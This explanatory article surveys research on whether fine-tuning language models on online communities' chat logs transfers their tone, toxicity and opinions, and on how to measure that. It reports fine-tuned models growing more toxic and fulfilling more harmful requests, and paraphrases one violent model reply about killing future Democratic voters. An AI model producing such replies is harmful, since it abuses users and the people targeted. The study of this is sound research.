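# Does training on a community's chat logs import that community's norms into a language model?

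## What are a community's norms, and how could a model learn them from chat logs?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which yields a base model, and then usually train it further to follow requests and behave as an assistant, which yields an instruction-tuned model. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. That text often comes from an online community's chat logs, such as forum threads, pairs of comments and replies, or messages from a private group. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), a study of machine-written answers to toxic comments, describes fine-tuning on about 5,000 comment-reply pairs from five busy political subreddits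 (Reddit's topic forums). It also notes that such data "could also introduce undesirable stylistic patterns".

That risk is easiest to see by comparing two forums. If we fine-tune one copy of an assistant on a courteous bicycle repair forum and another copy on an abusive one, both will pick up much the same facts about gears and brakes. We can then ask each copy a beginner's question to see whether it has also picked up its forum's manners.

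The two copies' answers may differ in tone, which includes their length, formality, slang and humor. They may also differ in toxicity, meaning how rude, hateful or abusive they are, which researchers usually estimate with a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. The copies may hold different opinions and values too. For example, one might recommend a helmet while the other mocks people who wear them. A forum can be curt and full of private jokes without being abusive, and its members can express repellent views politely. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, mention a test in which one widely used classifier rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love fuhrer" 3%. A model could therefore adopt a community's politics without its toxicity score changing.

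Before any testing, a reasonable guess is that a model will pick up tone most easily, because nearly every post displays it. Whether it will pick up opinions is harder to predict, since many posts in a repair forum express none.

### What members do and what they approve of

A community norm is a shared expectation about how members talk and what they approve or reject. The social psychology paper *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. In its first experiment, hospital visitors returning to a parking garage found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. When the floor was clean, 11% of them dropped the handbill on it, compared with 41% when the experimenters had littered the floor. If visitors had just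 seen a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, 6% littered when it was clean and 54% when it was already littered. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in every condition, but visitors littered more when the floor was already littered.

Online communities write down some of their injunctive norms. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the debating forum r/ChangeMyView, treats a community's posted rules as norms of this kind. Votes are a rougher sign of approval. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) infers unwritten norms by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring comments under the same post, and *VASTU* (2026) sorts comments into approved and less approved by their score within each subreddit. *VASTU* also found that language models struggle to recognise what a community values, even when that is their assigned task.

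A community's behavior can differ greatly from its rules. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025), in its account of Reddit, cites earlier work that found around half of users take part without following the guidelines. Park and colleagues measured how much disapproved speech stays visible in 97 of Reddit's most popular communities, using eight prohibitions that nearly all of them share, such as bans on personal attacks and bigotry. In 2016, 6.25% of comments broke one of the eight, and 4.28% did in 2020–21. Moderators had removed about one in twenty of these violations in the earlier period and one in ten in the later, so most remained available for a model to train on.

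### How people pick up a subreddit's level of toxicity

Political communities on Reddit differ as sharply as the two bicycle forums. In *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020) looked for political subreddits whose toxicity was both steady and unusual. They measured toxicity as the monthly share of comments that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored above 0.5. In 65 subreddits, that share varied by no more than two percentage points over at least three months and was more than two points from the average for political subreddits. In r/NeutralPolitics, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with an average of 22.2% at the time, while r/uncensorednews was 14.3 points above the average.

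Members come and go, so something must reproduce these levels. Rajadesingan and colleagues compared newcomers' comments before, during and after their first month in a subreddit, in order to weigh four possible processes:

| Process | Pull towards the subreddit's level, per point of its distance from the average |
|---|---|
| Selection: joiners already differ from people who stay away | 0.284 |
| Learning before the first comment | 0.591 |
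| Retention: newcomers who fit in stay longer | 0.098 |
| Learning after the first comment | about 0 |

Learning before the first comment had by far the largest effect. People who joined r/NeutralPolitics were 13.2 points less toxic in their first comment there than they had been in other political subreddits the month before. People who joined r/uncensorednews were 10.4 points more toxic by the same comparison.

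This bears on language models because the newcomers adjusted before anyone in the community had answered or voted on anything they wrote. They had mostly the visible text to learn from, which is what a chat log preserves. The inference is limited because newcomers could also read the posted rules, and moderation bots may have deleted some rude first attempts before the researchers' archive could capture them. Deletion cannot explain, however, why newcomers to the harsher subreddits became more toxic.

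The adjustment was also local, as the same people posted toxic comments elsewhere at their old rates in the month after joining. However, *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic* examines whether people who comment in partisan subreddits are also more toxic where politics is irrelevant, and PsyPost's *Politically engaged redditors tend to be more toxic* reports that they are, across 6.3 million users. The two findings are compatible because some people are ruder than others everywhere, and joining one more forum does little to change that. Neither finding settles much about models, since a person who joins r/uncensorednews keeps other ways of speaking for other places, whereas fine-tuning alters weights that the model may use for every task.

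### The routes from logs to model

Chat logs can reach a model in four ways. The first is pretraining, where forum pages are mixed with so much other text that one community's influence is hard to isolate. The second is fine-tuning, which concentrates that influence. Researchers often fine-tune by low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. Because the inner dimension of B and A is small, training adjusts only a tiny fraction of the usual number of values and produces a compact adapter that a developer can attach or remove.

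In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with an inner dimension of 16 for IBM's Granite 4.1-3B, an instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters. Each training example named a community, gave a post and the comments leading up to a reply, and set the member's actual reply as the text to predict. Before training, the model's replies were far from the communities' own text in their mix of positive and negative sentiment, with a divergence of 0.30, where zero means identical. The subreddit adapter reduced this to 0.07, but an adapter that pooled every community without distinguishing them reached 0.09, which suggests that much of the shift was towards Reddit comments in general.

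The other two routes are reward modelling and retrieval. In the first, a developer trains a reward model to predict which replies a community upvotes, then trains the assistant to produce replies that score well. In the second, a retrieval system finds stored posts when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input, without changing its weights.

### Why prediction copies frequency

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both minimise the next-token loss:

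L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

A token is a word or a piece of one. Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the tokens before it, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The sum runs over every position in the training text. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a great deal if that probability was near 0.

Suppose a context appears N times in the logs, and token k follows it n_k times. If the model gives token k probability p_k, those occurrences add −Σ n_k log p_k to the loss. Given that the probabilities must sum to one, this total is smallest when every p_k equals n_k / N, the token's observed frequency in that context.

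Suppose a forum's log contains 100 replies to beginners, of which 30 open with an insult and 70 with help. If each kind of opening is treated as a single token, a model that gives the insult a probability of 0.30 has a total loss of about 61 on these openings, using natural logarithms. A politer model that gives it a probability of 0.05 has a loss of about 93, and a model that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 0.30, even if every member of the forum disapproved of those 30 replies, because the loss formula has no term for approval.

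A model can learn about disapproval when members express it in writing. If "don't talk to newcomers like that" often follows an insult, the model learns that a rebuke is a likely next comment. This gives it some information about the injunctive norm, in the form of a fact about what people in the forum tend to write. A downvote without a comment provides no such information unless the developer adds the score to the text.

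In practice, fine-tuning stops well short of the minimum loss. Ghaffari and colleagues made one pass over their data at a low learning rate, and an instruction-tuned model starts with strong tendencies. Training pushes the model toward the forum's frequencies, but how far a given model moves has to be tested by experiment.

### What the logs leave out or distort

A chat log gives more weight to members who write more, so its norms can differ from those of most members. Imagine a forum with 1,000 members, ten of whom write half the text. Suppose that 20% of those ten members' comments are insulting, compared with 2% of everyone else's, and that all comments are the same length. Then 11% of the comments in the log are insulting, while the average member's rate is 2.2%. A model that matched the log would be insulting about five times as often as the average member.

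Opinions shift in the same way. If nine of the ten prolific members and 30% of the rest favour a proposal, 31% of the forum supports it, but 60% of the text about it is favourable. This assumes that everyone mentions the proposal equally often per word they write.

Real communities can be nearly this lopsided. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, and found that the most active 10% of commenters wrote half of them. In a machine-classified sample, 15.2% of comments from the top 1% were hateful and another 44.8% were uncivil. Among comments from the least active 40%, 5.8% were hateful and another 33.2% were uncivil.

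Prolific members are not necessarily the nasty ones, though. If the ten prolific members of the imaginary forum were patient experts who never insulted anyone, its log would make the membership look kinder than it is. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023) found that the 3.1% of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment wrote a third of all comments, but that how much an account posted had almost no correlation with toxicity (r = 0.01). The 3.1% figure depends on a strict cut-off. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data and got 33.1% when they lowered the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5.

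Moderators' removals also make the conversation in a log look kinder than it was, and how much kinder depends on the archive. The public collection that Rajadesingan and colleagues began with had no removed comments. Even with a second archive that had captured posts within seconds, they could not recover 57% of the 1.4 million comments removed from the political subreddits they studied. Two developers could therefore download the same community from different archives and train on noticeably different text. A log without the removed comments also lacks some of the clearest evidence of what the community rejects.

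Members who never post leave no text in a chat log. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans into six private subreddits to discuss politics for four weeks, and only 331 posted. Among those who paid attention, people who found the discussion toxic and disrespectful were more likely to stay silent. Among those who posted, the ones who found it toxic posted more. A log from such a group under-represents members put off by its tone.

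The vocabulary members use in a community is only partly the community's own. In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) modelled comments in 112 subreddits as a mixture of the local vocabulary and the vocabularies of other subreddits where each user had recently posted. The mixture predicted unseen comments modestly better than a model in which everyone conforms completely, and far better than one in which nobody conforms. Conformity was higher in niche, strictly moderated communities and among long-standing members, so a log from a loosely moderated general forum probably contains a good deal of language from elsewhere.

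Sarcasm and slang are hard to interpret without the comments that came before them. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) found that humour was among the most widely upvoted qualities in the 80 subreddits it covered. One of its examples, from a forum about Android phones, is a comment signed "Tim Google" that replies to a sarcastic remark about a new phone's looks. Read alone, it suggests that the writer is confused about who runs which company. Ordinary words can also mislead, as Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) show in *From Utterances to Networks* with a forum for readers of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, where "book!" before a name means the character as portrayed in the novels. They gave their slang-detecting models the preceding comments where these existed. Ghaffari and colleagues also kept the post and earlier comments in each training example, but they cut every example off at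 512 tokens, so a joke that depends on a long thread may still appear in the training data as a plain statement.

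## How can we measure whether a model has taken on a community's norms?

Fine-tuning on a forum can change how rude a model is, how much the forum's members would like its replies, and what opinions it expresses. Rudeness is the easiest to measure, because a classifier can score thousands of replies with little effort. Researchers also have to find out how much of any change came from this particular community, since fine-tuning on almost any data alters a model.

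### Toxicity scores

Much of the research on toxicity relies on Perspective, the classifier that Rajadesingan and colleagues used. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built it, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until December 31, 2026. The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify. Its developers trained it on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it uses much the same definition.

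Perspective's toxicity scores are hard to interpret. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats a score as the probability that a text is toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool, disputes this because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Few forums are close to that toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment from a given forum has a 70% chance of being toxic. Most studies simply count the texts that score above a threshold, so their results depend heavily on the threshold chosen.

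Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can produce a polite reply one time and an abusive one the next. Gehman and colleagues therefore gave each model 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and generated 25 short continuations of each. They reported two measures:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts.
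- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

For GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, non-toxic openings gave an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%, compared with 0.75 and 88% for toxic openings.

Both measures describe the worst of a batch, which can make a model look far more toxic than a typical reply would suggest. If each reply independently has a probability r of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic reply in 25 is:

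P = 1 − (1 − r)^25

A model that is toxic in 1% of its continuations gets a toxicity probability of about 22%, and one that is toxic in 10% gets about 93%, so a tenfold difference in behavior becomes a fourfold difference in the result. At higher rates the measure barely distinguishes between models, since models that are toxic in 20% and 40% of continuations both score above 99%. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% would mean that only about 2.6% of its continuations were toxic.

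Some prompts are riskier than others, though. Suppose one prompt in ten always draws a toxic reply from a model and the other nine never do. The model's replies are still toxic 10% of the time, but its toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic reply when the same prompt is repeated) falls from 93% to 10%. If a study reports only one of these figures, readers can't work out the other. The per-reply rate is probably more useful for a chatbot that answers each person once, while the chance of at least one toxic reply matters more to someone who talks to it all day.

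Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability can disagree about which model is worse. In *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation*, Snoswell, Nelson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two copies of Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter base model, on forums for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. One copy learned from r/Incels and the other from r/ForeverAlone, which covers similar topics with less misogyny. The two measures, computed from Detoxify scores of the replies, ranked the copies in opposite orders. A word list specific to misogyny did separate them, so a general toxicity score can apparently miss the trait that makes a community distinctive.

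### What members approve of

A toxicity score is also a poor measure of whether members would welcome a reply. To measure that, *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the return potential model, which the social scientist Jackson proposed in 1966. The model is a curve that shows how much a group approves of each amount of a behavior. If a forum liked a little sarcasm but disliked a lot of it, the curve would rise and then fall. Its peak, the point of maximum return, marks the amount that members like best.

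Drawing this curve directly from votes would be misleading. Sarcastic comments might do well in a forum because they are also short, or because their authors post early in the day. ValueScope tries to remove such explanations in four steps:

1. A classifier places each comment on a scale, such as casual to formal. The researchers trained it on pairs of comments in which GPT-4 had picked the more formal one. A comment's score is the share of comparisons with other comments that it wins.
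2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters, rewrites the comment in five versions that differ along that scale while keeping the content. Filters then discard about a third of the rewrites.
3. A second model, trained separately for each subreddit, predicts each version's upvotes minus downvotes from its text, the post's title and the time of posting. Given two real comments, it picked the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time.
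4. The researchers compare the change in predicted votes with the change on the scale. In their illustration, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, so they credit the extra formality with three votes.

They measured politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humor, formality and verbosity in 13 subreddits, using comments from 2019 to 2023:

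| Topic | Subreddits |
|---|---|
| Gender | r/askmen, r/askwomen, r/asktransgender |
| Politics | r/libertarian, r/democrats, r/republican |
| Science | r/askscience, r/shittyaskscience, r/asksciencediscussion |
| Finance | r/stocks, r/pennystocks, r/wallstreetbets, r/wallstreetbetsnew |

In the political subreddits, predicted approval hardly changed between formal and neutral comments but dropped steeply as comments became more casual. Members of r/askscience favoured serious and supportive comments, and the preference for support was weaker in r/shittyaskscience, which mocks r/askscience. All the communities rewarded what members liked more than they punished what members disliked. Users of r/wallstreetbets were more polite and formal when they commented in r/stocks, but they changed much less in r/wallstreetbetsnew, a spin-off that dissatisfied members had founded.

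ValueScope measures injunctive norms (what members approve of) but not descriptive ones (what members usually do). The two can differ, since members may upvote supportive comments in a forum where hardly anybody writes them. To find out which kind of norm a model has absorbed, a researcher could place its replies on the same scale and check whether they have moved towards the members' average or towards the peak of the approval curve. This only works where the average and the peak are some distance apart.

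The rewrites are a weak point. Annotators who knew the subreddits judged 81% of the real comments to be human-written but only 50% of the rewrites, partly because the rewrites sounded "politically correct". The vote predictor learned from real comments, so the 73.9% figure may overstate how reliable its predictions are for the rewrites.

A much simpler method would be to ask a capable assistant whether a reply suits a community. *VASTU* tested how well that works. The benchmark contains 75,000 comments that members of 15 subreddits posted between May 2016 and February 2017. Half scored in the top 5% for their subreddit, and half fell below the 70th percentile. A model has to distinguish the two groups. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen higher-scoring comment above a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

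| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Treating the least toxic comments as the most valued | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, shown only the comment and the subreddit's description | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, also shown the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned for the task and shown the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

With plain prompts, the assistants rejected over 80% of the comments that members had valued. In the 150 GPT-4o errors examined, the model often marked comments down for swearing or brevity where members liked both, and dismissed gaming communities' in-jokes as irrelevant. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, it rated mistaken comments too highly when they sounded authoritative. Newer assistants may do better, but the benchmark is easier than everyday judgement because it omits every comment between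 the 70th and 95th percentiles. For now, a classifier trained on the community's own votes seems to judge comments better, though it also makes many mistakes.

*VASTU* measures whether a model can pick out the comments that a community's members prefer. A model might write just like a member without being able to do this, so its own replies need separate testing, for example by checking whether a classifier can tell them from members' comments.

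### What opinions the model expresses

Researchers usually look for opinions by giving models survey questions and comparing the answers with people's. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the format has a large effect on the result. They gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 statements and has no neutral option. When the prompt did not require a choice, four of the models never picked an option, and even Mistral 7B v0.1, which picked one most often, gave none about a quarter of the time. Most of the answers that picked no option included a reminder that an AI has no personal opinions.

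Forcing models to choose produced answers, but those answers were unstable. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Such small rewordings led it to contradict itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Models' positions changed again when they could answer in open-ended text.

Fine-tuning a model on forum comments may make it more willing to take sides, because forum members seldom say they have no opinions. If researchers force both the original and the tuned model to choose an option, they may mistake this increased willingness for a change of opinion. Recording refusals and neutral answers separately would prevent this mistake.

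Some studies measure the probability the model assigns to each option's letter as its first token, instead of reading its written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these probabilities badly misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, and that the mismatch is especially worrying on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions.

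*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared ways of getting survey answers from open models and found that restricting a model to the listed options predicted individual people's answers better than classifying its open-ended replies. Fixed options are therefore the right test for a model meant to stand in for survey respondents, but they are a poor guide to what a forum-tuned assistant would tell somebody who asks for advice.

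Fixed formats can also change how models compare with one another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a color and so on, with and without a one-word limit. The most popular answers mostly stayed the same, and oak led by a wide margin in both conditions. But the models ranked quite differently by how unusual their answers were, with a correlation of only 0.58 between the two formats. These were neutral word choices, so opinions may behave differently. If they behave the same way, whether a community's influence shows up could depend on the answer format, because that influence is a difference between models.

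Recent studies have collected open-ended text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both multiple-choice and free-text answers, partly because models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) lets models answer survey questions freely, then maps their answers to the survey's scale. Its mapping rules were right for 97.6% of 127 hand-labelled answers.

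A model can match a group's average answers and still not share its outlook. Suppose half of a forum's members want stricter gun laws, half want lower taxes, and hardly anybody wants both. A model could match both averages while usually expressing the two views together. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured this by comparing how answers to different questions correlate among people and across repeated runs of a model. With one set-up, Mistral 7B's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries. But its correlations were at a distance of 1.62 from Americans', while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The agreement on averages was also unstable. When the model always chose its most probable next word instead of sampling, its distance from Americans' averages rose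 from 0.022 to 0.188, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran.

All of these comparisons need the group's own answers. National surveys provide these, but most forums have no equivalent. Researchers can instead label the opinions in a forum's posts, but the posts over-represent the members who post the most.

### Isolating the community's share

Even a reliable measurement can mislead if researchers compare a community-tuned model only with the original. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, fine-tuned several small instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They tested the models on 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse. Toxic outputs from Google's Gemma-2B-IT rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, while those from Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat went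 from 6.3% to 5.8%. If the training text had come from an abusive forum, researchers could easily have blamed the forum for Gemma's increase.

A matched control deals with this problem. It is a model fine-tuned in the same way on other text of similar size, topic and format. A full comparison then has four parts, illustrated here with invented figures:

| Source of the replies | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
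| Original model | 2% |
| Matched control | 5% |
| Community-tuned model | 13% |
| The community's members | 25% |

Fine-tuning on comparable text raised the rate by 3 points, from 2% to 5%. The community's text raised it by a further 8 points, and those 8 are the best estimate of the community's own influence. The members' replies show how far the model could have gone. The gap between the control and the members is 20 points, and the community-tuned model closed 8 of them:

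(13 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 40%

Without the control, a researcher would attribute all 11 points to the community and conclude that the model had moved 48% of the way. The percentage is informative only when the community differs clearly from the control. If members were toxic in 6% of their replies, the gap would be one point, and a trivial change in the model could close it.

The same calculation applies to the Granite 4.1-3B adapters that Ghaffari and colleagues trained. If we use the adapter trained on all the communities' pooled text as the control, learning about particular communities accounts for only 0.02 of the subreddit adapter's 0.23 improvement in matching the communities' mix of sentiment. This estimate is conservative because the pooled text included each community's own comments.

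The meaning of the 8-point difference depends on the control. If the control for an abusive political forum is a cookery forum, the difference includes the effects of discussing politics rather than cookery. A milder political forum would better isolate the abusive forum's manners, but it would hide any norms that the two forums share. Using both controls would show how much of the effect comes from the topic.

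Chance can also produce differences of this size. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed, which governs details such as the order of the training examples. After four passes over the data, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. That nine-point spread is larger than the community's whole effect in the invented example. Researchers therefore need to train several copies of both the control and the community-tuned model, with different seeds, before they can attribute a difference to the text.

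Fraser and colleagues also tried a control that separates the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of the content. They had the model answer Dolly's questions and then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was only slightly more harmful than the original, and far less harmful than the model trained on the human-written answers. Unfamiliar text seems to cause most of the increase in harmfulness, so it is even more important that the control's text be as unfamiliar to the model as the community's.

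### Where the measurements go wrong

A control cannot cancel a classifier's errors if those errors fall more heavily on one community's way of writing. Hartmann and colleagues collect many examples from Perspective. It disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed, and early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also labelled replies that argue against hatred as hateful, while missing hatred expressed without the usual words. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Detoxify shares some of these faults, as its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. (When developers clean training data with such classifiers, the same errors can remove minority groups' writing.)

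Such errors can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a control model and a community-tuned model are both toxic in 5% of their replies, and a classifier catches 80% of the toxic replies from each. It wrongly flags 2% of the control's harmless replies but 8% of the community-tuned model's, because the tuned model's harmless replies contain more dialect and friendly swearing. The measured rates are then 5.9% and 11.6%, so training on the community's logs appears to have made the model almost twice as toxic.

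Counting words from a list can measure a community's topic rather than its attitude. A model trained on a forum about sexism will use many of the words on a list of misogynistic terms, whether it repeats the insults or criticises them. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020), people read 100 posts from r/TheRedPill that contained at least one term from such a list and found that 87 were misogynistic. The list would probably raise more false alarms in a feminist forum, because r/TheRedPill is notoriously misogynistic. *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (2020), which compares the toxicity and misogyny of several men's communities, warns that differences in their styles may affect the measurement tools in unknown ways.

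The choice of prompts also affects the measurement. If researchers test a model with posts from the forum it trained on, its replies may resemble members' comments only because the prompts do, and it may still answer unrelated questions as it did before that training. If they use only unrelated questions, they may miss a change that appears when the subject is familiar. Using forum posts kept out of the training data, neutral questions on the forum's topic, and questions about other subjects would show how widely the change applies. All the models need the same prompts, because a toxic opening strongly affected what GPT-2 wrote next.

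Scores from different years may not be comparable either. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring Gehman's prompts later cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The later scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A researcher who compares a community's toxicity score from an old study with a new model's score today could therefore find a difference caused entirely by changes to the classifier. Perspective also ignored everything after the first 501 characters, so abuse later in a long response would not have affected the score.

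### What human raters add

Human raters can check how often a classifier is wrong, and on which kinds of text. In a small check, Gehman and colleagues' own judgements agreed with the Perspective classifier on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a classifier used to compare a community's comments with a model's replies will be less accurate on the replies.

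Raters do not have to read everything. If they label a few hundred replies from each source, a researcher can estimate the classifier's hit rate, h, and its false-alarm rate, f, separately for each. The corrected rate is then:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

In the dialect example, this correction turns 5.9% and 11.6% back into 5% for both models. It is only as accurate as the estimates of h and f, and when toxic replies are rare, a few hundred labeled replies may include too few toxic ones to estimate h accurately.

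People who know the community can also recognise banter, old jokes and subtle contempt that a general classifier would misread. Outsiders can better judge how a reply would strike a newcomer. It therefore makes sense to recruit both, without telling them which replies came from real members and which from each model. They will not always agree. When three annotators familiar with the subreddits in ValueScope compared pairs of comments, their agreement averaged 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.40 for sarcasm in the finance forums. Averaging their judgements would hide the cases where members themselves are unsure what their norms allow.

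## Does fine-tuning on a community's posts change a model's tone and toxicity?

Fine-tuning on a community's posts can make a model considerably more toxic, even when it is prompted to reply respectfully. The cleanest evidence is in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (July 2026), where Lorenzo Cima and colleagues tried to build a model that could answer toxic comments in a way that suited the forum. They started with an instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, and prompted it to act as a subreddit's moderator and write a brief, respectful reply to a hateful comment. They varied the training text and the information in the prompt to create 36 configurations, each of which answered the same 128 toxic comments.

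They drew on three sets of training text:

| Training text | Pairs | Share that Perspective scored as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| MultiCONAN, curated answers to hate speech | 500 | 4.95% |
| Human interventions, written in reply to toxic Reddit comments | 2,974 | 1.46% |
| Ordinary comments and replies from five political subreddits | 5,000 or 7,500 (the paper gives both) | 19.36% |

Only the last set records how a community talks. It combines r/politics with two right-leaning forums (r/conservatives and r/the_donald) and two left-leaning ones (r/progressive and r/aoc), so we can attribute any effect only to political Reddit in general, not to one forum's norms.

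### From one toxic reply to seventeen

The original model gave no toxic replies, defined as those with a Perspective score above 0.5. After training on MultiCONAN alone, it gave one out of 128 (0.8%), and after training on both MultiCONAN and the subreddit pairs, it gave 17 (13.3%). One toxic reply from a Reddit-tuned configuration was about killing people before they could grow up and vote for Democrats.

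Cima and colleagues never trained a model on the subreddit pairs alone, so the 13.3% figure measures what the pairs add to a model also trained on MultiCONAN. The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training data, because adding the subreddit pairs made the training set at least ten times larger.

A difference between any two configurations could be due to chance, particularly as each wrote only one reply per comment. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to the replies from the whole design to estimate how much each ingredient multiplies the odds of a toxic reply (the probability of a toxic reply divided by the probability of a harmless one). The subreddit pairs multiplied the odds by 4.7. This typical effect is much smaller than the difference between 0.8% and 13.3% suggests, since the odds there rose from 1/127 to 17/111, a factor of about 19.

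Some configurations also put ten of the toxic commenter's earlier comments in the prompt. With this history, 7.6% of replies from Reddit-tuned configurations were toxic, compared with 9.9% without it. The toxicity therefore seems to come from the training text, nearly a fifth of which was toxic, rather than from imitating the commenter.

If the members' own rate is 19%, fine-tuning on the subreddit pairs moved the model about two-thirds of the way towards it. That fraction is probably too high, because every test comment was toxic and people are likely to be ruder than usual when they answer a toxic comment. Members in the same situation might well exceed 19%.

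The pattern is less clear in the average toxicity scores. Adding the subreddit pairs to MultiCONAN raised the average from 0.119 to 0.176, but adding the human interventions instead raised it to 0.285, even though those interventions were the least toxic text of all. This may be because Perspective tends to flag replies that argue against hatred, since a reply asking someone not to call people idiots has to contain the word "idiots". If that happened here, the share of replies above the threshold is probably a better measure than the average.

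### Shorter replies that no longer moderate

Changes in tone were far more common than toxic replies. Replies from configurations without fine-tuning averaged 73 tokens and five or six sentences, and 96% of them appealed to a norm of behavior, such as respect for other people. Replies from fine-tuned configurations averaged 17 tokens, usually in a single sentence, and only 20% appealed to a norm. One reply from a fine-tuned configuration was "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful."

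The researchers called a reply "unframed" if nothing marked it as moderation, meaning it gave the other person no instruction, appealed to no norm and did not open with a command. The original model never produced an unframed reply. After training on MultiCONAN, 82.8% of replies were unframed, and with the subreddit pairs added, 80.5% were. Across the whole experiment, MultiCONAN multiplied the odds of an unframed reply by 7.3 and the subreddit pairs by 2.1, while the human interventions had no significant effect.

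MultiCONAN's examples rebut a hateful claim without addressing the person who made it. The model apparently learned to do the same, so most of this change did not come from Reddit. Overloaded prompts do not explain the change either. When both models were given the earlier conversation and the commenter's history, the original model still never gave an unframed reply, while a model fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and the subreddit pairs did so 90.6% of the time.

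On another measure of style, fine-tuning on the subreddits did make a difference. Cima and colleagues compared the linguistic profile of the replies with that of the 128 toxic comments. The average distance was 29.0 for configurations without fine-tuning, 28.8 for those fine-tuned on other text, and 25.4 for those also fine-tuned on the subreddits. Fine-tuning on other text therefore barely changed the distance from the commenters' style, while adding the subreddits reduced it by roughly 12%.

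The researchers had nearly 4,800 crowdworkers rate a sample of 20 replies from each of seven configurations. All four fine-tuned configurations scored below the original model on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness, but the crowdworkers thought their replies sounded more human. These results would make sense if the model had learned to write like someone taking part in the argument, because curt one-line retorts are normal among forum members but are a poor way to moderate. The best-rated configurations used the original model with the preceding conversation in the prompt.

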